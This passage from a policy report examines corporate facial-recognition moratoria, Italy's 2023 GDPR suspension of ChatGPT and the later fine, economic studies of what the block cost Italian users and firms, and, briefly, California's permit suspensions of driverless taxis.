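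Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future called Amazon's pause "nothing more than a public relations stunt." She predicted that the company would spend the year improving its algorithms and then lobby for "industry-friendly" regulation (Fortune, 2020). Her prediction has not come true so far in one important respect, because Amazon has not resumed police sales for ordinary criminal investigations. But no federal law has passed that would have given Amazon the opportunity she feared.

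A company that will resume sales only after a law passes can also have a reason to push for that law. The strength of this incentive depends on how much the company loses in sales while it waits. Microsoft had no existing sales to US police to give up, so it could wait indefinitely at almost no cost.

### The FBI and Amazon's narrower wording

Amazon's announcement referred to "police use" of its facial recognition technology, but the restriction in its service terms covers only "police departments" using the face comparison feature "in connection with criminal investigations". The terms make an exception for finding missing people.

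The difference became important in January 2024, when FedScoop, a news site about government technology, reported that the US Justice Department's inventory of AI projects included an FBI project called Project Tyr. The FBI was customising Amazon's Rekognition to find images containing nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". S.T.O.P. (2024), a New York civil rights group, accused Amazon of breaking its moratorium.

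Amazon told Computer Weekly that Rekognition has many functions unrelated to faces, that nothing in the inventory showed a violation of the moratorium, and that the suggestion it had relaxed the moratorium was "false" (*Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*). Computer Weekly checked archived copies of the service terms and found no mention of the moratorium on 24 June 2020. The "criminal investigations" limit appeared on 26 June, sixteen days after Amazon announced the moratorium.

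Amazon is therefore right that the narrow version of its promise dates from soon after the original announcement. But most people heard only the announcement, which did not mention that limit. Consumer Reports also pointed out in 2020 that Amazon had never said it would stop working with federal clients such as the FBI and immigration officials.

The inventory does not show whether the FBI used Rekognition to compare faces. It does not contain the term "facial recognition", and the FBI declined to comment. Computer Weekly also asked Amazon whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies, but the reply it published did not answer the question.

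AWS's current terms appear to let some investigators use face comparison. Alongside the moratorium on use by "police departments", the terms set rules for "Law Enforcement Agencies" that use the feature in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before acting on a match, and the agency must publish a description of how it uses the system. The agency also needs a court order or similar review for sustained surveillance of one person, except in an emergency. These rules would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every such agency. The terms also offer an FBI statement as a model for the public description.

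Microsoft's ban also doesn't cover federal agencies such as the FBI. Its 2025 code of conduct for AI customers forbids facial recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States". However, the words "or for" make it broader in one respect than Amazon's clause, which refers only to use by the police. A contractor that searches faces on behalf of a city's police would break Microsoft's rule.

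Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleges in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to British law enforcement during the moratorium and indirectly supplied facial recognition to Russia in breach of US trade law. Amazon says it kept its promise, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. The allegation is weak evidence by itself, but it shows how hard it is to check a private moratorium, since only the company knows who its customers are.

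### IBM's contract with the British Home Office

A British contract was a clearer test of IBM's promise. In July 2023 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration and policing, published notice that IBM had won a contract for its Biometrics Matcher Platform (Home Office, 2023). The platform would offer facial recognition to immigration and law enforcement officials, according to documents described in Liberty Investigates' *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. IBM had earlier called for US export controls on the technology because other countries might use it to suppress dissent. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of stepping over "the body and memory of George Floyd" to win the business.

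IBM's contract was worth £54.7 million. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics and general purpose fear* listed its purposes as immigration control, passports and visas, and law enforcement investigations. Some journalists and rights groups thought IBM broke its 2020 commitment by supplying one-to-many matching, the kind of database search that American police run.

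The letter's wording gives IBM a defence. IBM gave up "general purpose" software, and a system built for one ministry is arguably not general purpose. IBM also promised not to support mass surveillance, and searching a database for one suspect is different from scanning a crowd. This is probably a valid reading of the letter, but it means the commitment does little to restrict sales to police, because it would not cover any force large enough to commission its own system.

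### The market the companies left

The moratoria could reduce police use only if the police had been buying from these companies. Microsoft had no US police customers. IBM's facial recognition business earned little if any revenue, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Biometric Update's *IBM pulls face biometrics and questions their use by law enforcement*. Amazon had police customers, but it was unclear how many, according to Khalili's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*.

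Smaller companies held most of the market. In mid-2020 Clearview AI, which built its database from scraped photographs, had 2,400 police customers in the United States and Canada, and the Japanese company NEC licensed facial recognition to 20 law enforcement agencies. *Tech Giants Face Off With Police* cites the Wall Street Journal for both figures. Ayonix, iOmniscient and Herta Security each served a handful of agencies. A policy associate at Georgetown Law told the Journal that most police contracts were with companies people had never heard of, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*.

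None of these specialists joined the larger companies in suspending sales. Clearview, Ayonix, Cognitec and iOmniscient all told CNN (2020) that they would keep selling to police, and several executives at smaller firms said their larger rivals had acted for political reasons. Clearview promised to "double down" and claimed to have solved racial bias in its software, but AI Business noted that nobody had independently verified this claim.

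Clearview already had its 2,400 customers when the moratoria were announced, so the moratoria can't explain that figure. Police use grew afterwards, but much of that growth might have happened anyway. The evidence therefore doesn't show that Clearview gained customers because of the moratoria, though it does suggest that police departments could still find the software without the three well-known suppliers.

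Smith had warned about this when he announced Microsoft's decision. If responsible companies "cede this market to those that are not prepared to take a stand", he said, they would not serve the country or the lives of Black Americans well. He was arguing for legislation, but his point also implies that a voluntary moratorium may make things slightly worse by leaving police with suppliers that impose fewer rules. There is no good evidence that this happened in 2020, mainly because the departing companies had so few police customers.

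### Axon and face matching on body cameras

Axon, which makes police body cameras, gave up something closer to its main business when it declined in 2019 to add face matching to them, on the advice of its own ethics board. Neither the board nor Axon had to wait for Congress. An advisory board can also judge whether the technology has improved enough to reconsider the decision, which cannot be inferred from a legislature's inaction. The weakness is that the company can change its mind, and Axon reportedly began a trial of face matching on body cameras with police in Edmonton, Canada, in 2025.

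If the reports are right, Axon's restraint lasted about six years. The trial also took place outside the United States, so a promise limited to American police would not have prevented it.

Microsoft's code of conduct forbids police anywhere in the world from using its services for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings, including body and dashboard cameras. The company had already refused a California police department that wanted real-time recognition on both kinds of camera, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. This is the best-documented sale that any of the companies' commitments may have prevented, although Microsoft attributed the refusal to its wider AI principles, and the department may have found another supplier.

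### Whether the moratoria changed anything

Campaigners had reason to see the announcements as a victory. EFF wrote at the time that "activism is working" and that IBM and Amazon had admitted the technology's harm, but this overstates Amazon's position. In its statement, Amazon referred only to a need for rules on ethical use and did not mention wrongful arrests, racial bias or any harm its software had done.

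Microsoft is the main evidence that company norms changed. It kept its restriction on US police and added others. In 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply for access to facial recognition and gave existing customers a year to do the same (*Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*). It also removed tools that inferred sensitive attributes from people's faces. These limits apply to customers of all kinds, including some who were paying, so they are better evidence of a real change than the original promise not to sell to police.

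There is less evidence that the moratoria gave lawmakers useful time. When Amazon extended its pause, the ACLU (2021) said the threats from police facial recognition were "identical" to those of the year before. Some state legislatures passed limits in the following years, but nothing clearly links those laws to the companies' announcements. Cities had already begun passing bans in 2019, before any of the three companies acted.

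The other reading, that the moratoria cost the companies little and left the business to other vendors, fits the sales evidence better. It is strongest for Microsoft and IBM. For Amazon, it depends on a customer count the company has never published. A company that stops selling to police can guarantee only that they won't use its own product, and in 2020 most American police departments that wanted facial recognition were already buying it from other vendors.

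## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which allows national authorities to limit or ban a company's use of personal data. OpenAI therefore lacked the freedom of the companies that stopped selling facial recognition to police in 2020, which set their own terms and could change them at any time.

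### The data breach of 20 March

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview and began selling a subscription, ChatGPT Plus, two months later. On 20 March 2023 a bug in an open-source library showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and card details, including the last four digits and expiry date. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day and emailed everyone who might have been affected, including 440 people in Italy, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the Italian inquiry.

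OpenAI reported the breach to Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 23 March, within the GDPR's 72-hour limit, but did not report it to the Garante, which learned of it from the press. OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary the next day, and it later said it had assumed in good faith that the Irish authority would share the information. The Garante replied that OpenAI had no establishment in the European Union at the time, so it should have notified the Italian authority directly. The same question of which authority had jurisdiction later decided the case.

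### The order of 30 March

Ten days after the breach, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed order no. 112. He signed it alone, under an emergency procedure for cases in which the four-member board cannot meet in time, and the board ratified it on 8 April. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, summarised its four grounds:

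- OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data.
- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data.
- OpenAI's terms reserved ChatGPT for people aged 13 or over, but it did not check anyone's age, so younger children could receive unsuitable answers.

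The breach was not one of the grounds for the order. The order cites media coverage of ChatGPT and does not mention the breach, although the Garante's public announcement did, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported. OpenAI had already corrected the fault, so the Garante had little reason to act against a repeat. It alleged mostly ongoing legal violations, and stopping those is ordinary enforcement. The order was precautionary mainly because the Garante issued it before completing its investigation, and because nobody had measured the harm to children that it was partly meant to prevent.

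The order limited data processing and did not expressly block ChatGPT. Azzollini (2023) stressed this distinction in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, but the distinction had little practical effect because a chatbot cannot answer people in Italy without processing their data. OpenAI disabled the service for Italian users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

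The Garante made no finding about the general safety of ChatGPT or the model behind it. It did not examine whether the model could help someone commit a crime or whether OpenAI could control it. Its concerns about children and false statements were the closest it came to assessing general safety.

The order also did not stop OpenAI from training models outside Italy. It covered only the data of people in Italy, so the company could keep using everyone else's. Read literally, it also covered information about people in Italy that OpenAI had already gathered from the web, wherever the company used it. Blocking Italian users did not end that use, since someone in France could still ask ChatGPT about a person in Rome. The Garante did not mention this in its next order.

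### Nine conditions for coming back

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and two days later its managers spoke to the authority's board by video. In letters on 6 and 7 April, the company asked the Garante to lift the restriction. The Garante replied on 11 April with order no. 114, published as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set nine conditions. The authority would suspend the March order once OpenAI had met the first seven, due by 30 April. The last two had later deadlines.

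| Condition | Due in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain to users and non-users how it trains on personal data, and what their rights are | 30 April | Published a policy on training in the privacy and help sections of its website |
| 2. Let users and non-users object to its use of data about them that came from third parties | 30 April | Gave European users a form for objections and deletion requests, plus an email address |
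| 3. Let people correct inaccurate data about themselves, or delete it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests by form or email, and said it was still researching correction |
| 4. Show the privacy notice before registration, and to existing users when they return | 30 April | Put links on the home, login and registration pages, and in a window for existing users |
| 5. Stop relying on a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and use consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
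| 6. Let users object to training on their data, if it relies on legitimate interest | 30 April | Provided an opt-out form |
| 7. Add an age gate that excludes minors by the age they declare | 30 April | Blocked people who gave an age under 13, and admitted those aged 13 to 17 who declared parental consent |
| 8. Submit a plan for verifying ages, and begin carrying it out by 30 September | 31 May | Proposed several methods in May and chose an outside company, Yoti, in September |
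| 9. Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without prior agreement |

On 28 April OpenAI told the Garante in writing that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day. That was 17 days after the second order and two days before the deadline. OpenAI extended several of the changes to the rest of Europe, and some to users elsewhere, according to ANSA (2023).

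The age gate was weaker than the one the Garante had ordered. Garante Privacy's press release *ChatGPT* (2023) said that new users would have to declare that they were over 18. The Fix's *Why ChatGPT is back in Italy and what its return tells us* describes how OpenAI instead asked returning users to confirm, by clicking a green button, that they were 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. Although a child of ten could also have clicked the button, the Garante let the service return and acknowledged OpenAI's "steps forward".

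ChatGPT did not have proper age checks in Italy until the autumn. By November 2023, users there could prove their age with a selfie, an identity document or a small temporary charge to a credit card. Yoti, which ran the checks, passed only the result to OpenAI. The selfie method's average error was 1.79 years, too large to reliably tell a twelve-year-old from a thirteen-year-old.

The information campaign went badly. On 15 May the newspaper *La Repubblica* printed an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and OpenAI placed notices in that paper and *La Stampa*. Three days later the Garante objected that OpenAI had done this without its prior agreement. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages, but in June the Garante told the company its plans fell short of expectations. ChatGPT was already back online by then, so the Garante could no longer offer to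 lift the block in return for a better campaign, and it made the failure one of its charges instead.

### The training data and the model

The conditions mostly changed what people could see and do on OpenAI's website. None required OpenAI to retrain or withdraw a model, or to show that it had lawfully trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which then ran the free and paid versions of ChatGPT.

Even the condition on legal basis applied only to users' data, such as their conversations. OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that more than 99% of the data in the main stage of training came instead from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI filtered out some sites that held a lot of personal data, but said it could not exclude personal information in advance because a model needs some of it to learn how language works and to understand users' questions.

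An objection form can keep somebody's data out of future training, but it does not remove what a finished model has already learned. Correcting a false statement is also difficult, because a model has no entry for each person that an engineer could edit. OpenAI told the Garante that it corrected errors where it could, for example by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), and that where this failed, it kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. This may be enough for someone who only wants ChatGPT to stop repeating a falsehood, but it does not delete the data.

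The legal basis for training also remained in dispute. Legitimate interest allows a company to use personal data without consent if people's rights and interests do not outweigh its reasons. The Garante let OpenAI rely on this basis for users' data but kept the power to review the choice. It argued that OpenAI should have identified a legal basis before it began training, and at the latest by the launch in November 2022. OpenAI's earliest written assessment was a draft dated 24 February 2023.

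OpenAI answered that it had not expected a research preview to become a major consumer service, and that the GDPR began to apply only once people in Europe were using ChatGPT as one. It had published technical papers describing its training methods long before that. This is a possible defence for the years of research before the launch, but a weaker one for the months afterwards, because even on OpenAI's account the draft came almost three months after ChatGPT launched.

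### The €15 million fine

The Garante continued its inquiry after ChatGPT returned. It sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024, decided the case on 2 November and announced the result on 20 December. It fined the company €15 million for five violations:

- not reporting the March 2023 breach to the Garante
- not showing that it had identified a legal basis for training before it started
- giving people inadequate information about its use of their data
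- having no system to check ages
- not carrying out the 2023 information campaign

The list did not include inaccurate statements about people, which had been one of the grounds for the suspension. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, using a power in the national privacy code for the first time, according to its press release (Garante Privacy (2024)).

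OpenAI called the €15 million fine "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, SecurityWeek reported. The company said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period under investigation, according to Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024). That would put the revenue at a little over €750,000.

OpenAI appealed to the Court of Rome, and filing the appeal automatically suspended the order to run a campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. A single judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the regulator's entire decision on 18 March 2026.

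### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI had raised ten objections, but the judge ruled only on jurisdiction. Her judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), was based on the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. If a company processes data across several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment takes the lead, and the other national authorities work through it. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each country's authority can act in its own territory. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT or when Italy suspended the service.

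On 15 February 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. The Garante had sent its charges 20 days earlier, and it did not decide on the fine until more than eight months later. The GDPR has no explicit rule on what happens to a case already under way when such a change occurs.

To fill the gap, the judge used a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, the one-stop-shop rule applies to a company that sets up an EU establishment during a case. The case then moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The opinion is not binding law, but the judge treated it as authoritative guidance. She concluded that the Garante should have sent the case to Dublin in February 2024.

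The Garante had sent part of the case to Ireland. It argued that Ireland should take over violations that were still continuing, while Italy kept those that had ended before February 2024, such as the failure to report the breach. The judge found no legal basis for this division. According to the opinion, the problem arises "mainly" with continuing violations, and she read that to mean it could also arise with finished ones. She also objected that the Garante's approach would require an authority to decide what kind of violation had occurred before it knew whether it could hear the case. Other national authorities investigating OpenAI had already passed their files to Ireland.

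The judge left the 2023 orders in place and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR or whether the fine was too large. She accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the penalty case in January 2024, and noted that the GDPR lets a national authority take urgent provisional measures even when another country's authority has the lead. The judgment therefore weakens Italy's fine as a precedent much more than it weakens the suspension.

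It is less clear whether any authority can still punish OpenAI for what it did at ChatGPT's launch. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects Ireland to take up the alleged violations. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga disagree, arguing in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's establishment there, so it may not cover conduct that ended before that establishment existed.

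Christakis and Monga give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. If a DeepSeek subsidiary were recognised a month before one of these authorities issued a fine, the Rome court's reasoning would defeat that fine and every other pending case. They suggest the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question. Their worry seems justified, since the judge explained why Italy lost the case but never showed that Ireland could punish finished violations.

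The Garante received the ruling on 19 March 2026 without its full reasoning and said it could not yet assess whether to appeal, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The reasoning became public on 28 May. In June, PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) noted that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, but did not report that the Garante had done so.

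### Whether the suspension was proportionate

Complaints about proportionality have mostly concerned the fine. The Cross-Border Data Forum article compares it with the €20 million penalty that Clearview AI received for much more intrusive surveillance. Early critics of the suspension focused more on how the Garante had acted. In a mailing-list message that Benedetto (2023) quoted in his reply, the lawyer Carlo Blengino complained that the Garante gave no reasons in its order for claiming exceptional urgency. Blengino had a point, because the Garante did not explain why the matter could not wait for a board meeting, even though ChatGPT had been online for four months and OpenAI had already fixed the bug.

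The Garante also had a milder option, of the kind that the European Commission's guidance on precaution asks officials to consider. It could have sent OpenAI the same conditions in March, let ChatGPT keep running, and threatened to suspend it if the company missed the deadline. Italian users and firms would have kept their access, and leaving the service running for those four weeks would probably have reduced protection only slightly if OpenAI had complied as quickly.

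The best argument for the suspension is that OpenAI might not have made changes without it. The Cross-Border Data Forum article, which is otherwise sceptical about European enforcement, credits the suspension with getting OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age verification within weeks. It also says that pressure from European regulators helped bring about OpenAI's presence in Europe, and that none of these changes would have happened voluntarily.

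Some of the changes credited to the suspension had begun before it. OpenAI drafted a legal assessment in February, mentioned legitimate interests in its privacy policy on 14 March, and incorporated its Irish subsidiary six days before the order. Within weeks of the order it added a button for users to confirm their age, but it did not introduce real age verification until the autumn.

The Garante probably did cause some of the other changes. At the end of March, OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English, new users could not easily read it before signing up, and it told non-users nothing about training. OpenAI changed all of this within a month. It did less well on the information campaign, which was due after ChatGPT had returned, and this also suggests that the block made a difference. But OpenAI did not ignore the Garante once the service was back, since it still arranged age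 verification.

Age verification itself reduced users' privacy, because users in Italy had to give Yoti a selfie, an identity document or card details. OpenAI told the Garante that Yoti deleted the selfies immediately and the data from identity documents within about a day, which limits the loss of privacy but does not eliminate it.

The suspension appears to have sped up some modest improvements in transparency and user choice. The case for taking ChatGPT offline immediately is weaker. It rested mostly on the danger to young children, since this was the least reversible harm the Garante named, but in April the authority accepted a remedy that any child could bypass with one click.

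## What the Italian suspension cost users and firms

Italy suddenly lost ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 while its neighbours kept it, so economists could estimate some of the harm by comparing Italy with them. One team studied programmers, and another studied listed companies and the analysts who follow them. Their estimates are much less certain than journalists and a university press office implied when they presented the early results as proof that the block did serious damage.

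### How the comparison works

Both teams used versions of difference-in-differences, the method Taliaferro applied to facial recognition bans. Suppose, hypothetically, that the share of Italian programmers who publish code on a typical day falls from 20% before a block to 18% after it. That fall could have many causes. Over the same days, the share in France, which has no block, rises from 22% to 23%. If the Italian share would otherwise have risen by the same one point, to 21%, the estimated effect of the block is (18 − 20) − (23 − 22) = −3 percentage points.

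The method is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the block, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the groups moved together beforehand and run placebo tests, which apply the same calculation to a period when nothing happened. The assumption was risky in Italy because the first working week of the block ended on Good Friday. If Italians wind down for Easter earlier than the French do, the estimated effect of the block will wrongly include that difference.

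### The reported 50% fall in programmers' output

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, keeps a public, timestamped record of much of their work. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used this record in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* to compare 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Their preferred measure was releases, which are packaged versions of programs that other people can download. They compared the Monday and Tuesday before the block with the Monday and Tuesday after it.

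Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the comparison group, about half the average of 2.4%. Discover Magazine's *How Italy's Ban on ChatGPT Revealed That Coders Already Rely On It* repeated the economists' summary that the output of Italian GitHub users had dropped by around 50%.

That summary is far too broad. Roughly 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so the estimate amounts to about a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 10% to about 90%. Three wider measures of activity showed no significant change, and users who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure. The effect was no longer present over the next three working days.

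### Experienced and less experienced programmers

A year later, the same economists replaced that study with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison group and covered four working days on each side of the block. Their main measure was whether a user produced anything on a given day, such as a change to the code, a release or a closed issue (a bug report or task marked as finished). They counted users as less experienced if their GitHub account dated from 2017 or later, a rough guide to skill.

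They found no significant effect on output overall. Programmers with newer accounts seemed to produce slightly more without ChatGPT, and users as a whole closed fewer issues. Their main estimates allowed for different trends in Italy and the other countries over the eight days, and an alternative set left those trends out. The table gives both sets in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

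| Outcome on a given day | Average | Effect, allowing for trends | Effect, without trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any output, all users | 23.1% | +0.6 (−0.9 to +2.1) | +1.2 (+0.3 to +2.0) |
| Any output, less experienced | 23.4% | +1.9 (−0.2 to +4.0) | +1.8 (+0.6 to +3.0) |
| Any output, experienced | 22.9% | −0.8 (−2.9 to +1.3) | +0.5 (−0.6 to +1.7) |
| Closed an issue, all users | 1.4% | −0.45 (−0.88 to −0.02) | −0.05 (−0.27 to +0.17) |

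Two of Kreitmeir and Raschky's results change when the trends are left out, although they describe their results as stable across these choices. Without the trends, output rose significantly for all users, and the fall in closed issues nearly vanished. Eight days of data are too few to show which version is right. Both versions rule out anything close to a lasting halving of output. In the main version, the interval for all users runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%.

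The result on quality held up best after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. The economists measured quality by the share of programmers' proposed changes that project owners agreed to merge. For less experienced users, this share rose by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.6%. An average that low suggests the measure mostly records whether a user had anything merged that day, which is closer to quantity than quality. A different version of the ratio showed no significant change.

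In a placebo test comparing the two weeks before the block, the merge measure fell by 0.6 points from the first week to the second for less experienced Italians relative to the comparison group, a drop significant only at the looser 10% level. The second week was also the "before" week in the main study, so part of the later rise may have been a return to normal.

The economists think the gain occurred because ChatGPT had been giving wrong answers that beginners struggled to spot. They cite a test by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also accept that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction. GitHub's records don't show who was using ChatGPT, so they can't be used to separate these explanations.

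There is some evidence that experienced programmers became less productive. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared people working on the same projects in Italy and abroad, and found that experienced Italians' daily chance of producing anything on a given project fell by about a fifth. The comparison has the advantage of holding the project constant, but it covers only about a third of the users.

### Getting round the block

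A virtual private network (VPN) routes a person's internet traffic through another country, so an Italian user could appear to OpenAI to be in France. Tor, a free network that hides where its users are, can do the same. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used data from other EU countries to estimate what Italian interest in these tools would have been without the block. On the first working day after the block began, Google's index of searches for VPNs was 52 percentage points above that estimate, and it averaged 21 points above it over the week. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

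TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reported a much larger figure, a 400% increase in Italian VPN traffic. The figure came from AtlasVPN, which sells VPNs and had an obvious interest in publicising it. None of these numbers measures how many people reached ChatGPT, because a search index doesn't count people and VPNs have many other uses.

Workers in large companies probably found the block harder to get around, since many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It used measures designed to detect AI-written text and found signs that financial analysts in Italy used AI less during the block.

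Some people got around the suspension, so the measured harm to users and firms was smaller than it would have been under a block nobody could escape. Circumvention also reduced the suspension's benefit, because these people kept giving OpenAI personal data before the company had made the changes the Garante wanted.

### Share prices of exposed companies

The largest estimate of harm comes from the stock market. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 in the rest of the EU and the United Kingdom by industry, size and profitability. It classed companies in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed, because generative AI could help with many of their tasks. It excluded banks and insurers, partly because European financial markets were unstable that spring.

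This comparison used exposure rather than time as its second difference. After adjustments, exposed Italian companies returned about 4 percentage points less than other Italian companies over the four weeks. In the rest of Europe, exposed companies returned 4.7 points more than the others. These two differences are 8.7 points apart, or 9.2 after also adjusting for industry differences, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 15. In the same kind of comparison, younger and smaller Italian companies also did about 7 points worse.

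More than half of the 8.7-point gap comes from the gains of exposed companies abroad, so exposed Italian companies did not lose 9% of their value. The gap measures the block's effect only if Italian companies would otherwise have shared those gains. The result held when the researchers matched companies in other ways or used only British ones for comparison, which makes it less likely that an odd choice of companies produced it. But news that affected only Italian technology companies during those four weeks would still distort it.

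Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant effect on the Italian stock market as a whole. They suggest that large established companies may have gained because their smaller rivals lost a cheap tool. Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023), a press article from one researcher's university, claimed in its headline that the ban hurt the economy, which the researchers' paper doesn't establish.

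Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn over many years. A company valued at 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. A 9-point gap is therefore far too large to represent four weeks of lost productivity. If the block caused it, investors must have worried mainly about future restrictions on AI in Italy. The exposed companies did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits that explanation but also a cause unrelated to the block.

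### Analysts and trading

The evidence on analysts is more convincing, because it compares people who followed the same company. The 2023 working paper by Bertomeu and colleagues covered 177 analysts and 112 Italian companies. During the block, the chance that a company's Italy-based analysts issued any forecast in a month fell by 10.9 percentage points relative to its analysts abroad, with a standard error of 5 points. News about the company should have affected both groups, but differences in the Easter holidays could still explain part of the gap.

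The study also appeared in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* in August 2025. The published abstract adds that forecasts became less accurate and does not mention the fall in share prices.

Both versions report that bid-ask spreads widened. The spread is the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share, and it tends to grow when some investors know much more than others. In the working paper, Italian spreads rose by nearly 3% of the share price relative to the comparison group, while the average spread across the sample was 1.6%. That seems a very large effect for losing one chatbot that had been public for four months, and something else in the Italian market may have contributed.

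### What the studies leave out

None of these studies measured the benefit of the suspension. OpenAI gave people clearer information and a way to object to training on their data, and nobody has estimated what those changes were worth to them. A finding that the block cost money therefore can't show that it was a mistake, and Bertomeu and colleagues say their results do not measure welfare. The studies also didn't directly examine students, people who used ChatGPT at home, or private companies that don't publish code.

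The block left other AI tools available. GitHub Copilot, which uses OpenAI's technology to suggest code as a programmer types, kept working. Kreitmeir and Raschky name Google's Bard as another alternative, but it had a waiting list and did not launch in the EU until July, so few Italians could have switched to it. The estimates measure the effect of losing one product, and a halt to all generative AI would presumably have hurt users and firms more.

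The weekly cost of a longer block could have been higher or lower. Companies would have had time to find substitutes, but they might have fallen behind foreign competitors that still had ChatGPT. In a worldwide stop, no competitor would have that advantage, and a VPN would not restore access. Economists would also have no unaffected country for comparison, so they could not repeat these studies.

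### Why the 2023 estimates don't scale to 2026

The total loss from a suspension depends on how many people use the system, how much each of them gains from it, how easily they can replace it and how long the suspension lasts. Multiplying a 2023 estimate by the growth in AI use since then accounts only for the number of users. Suppose that 10% of programmers had used ChatGPT in 2023 and that blocking it had reduced total output by 1%. If 60% used such a tool in 2026, this method would give a loss of 6%. But if the newer tool helped each user three times as much, the loss would be 18%, and if most users could switch to a rival within an hour, it might be close to zero.

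The effect could even reverse. If less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT because its answers were often wrong, losing a more accurate model would make them do worse. In March 2023, most people were still typing questions into a website, but companies have since had more than three years to build AI into their products and routines. Removing a model that runs inside other software can stop work that people may not think of as using AI.

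Multiplying the estimate would also enlarge its error. The main 2024 estimate for all programmers is consistent with anything from a 4% fall in output to a 9% rise. Multiplied by six, that range would run from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a half, which is too wide to be useful to a government estimating the cost of suspending a frontier model.

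## Permit suspensions of self-driving cars after crashes

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can stop driverless taxis more easily than Italy's data protection authority could stop ChatGPT, because no company may run the taxis on the state's public roads without a DMV permit. The Italian authority had to allege violations of a general privacy law. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again. In November 2026 the DMV used a milder version of the same power against Waymo, the market leader.

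### What a permit lets a regulator do

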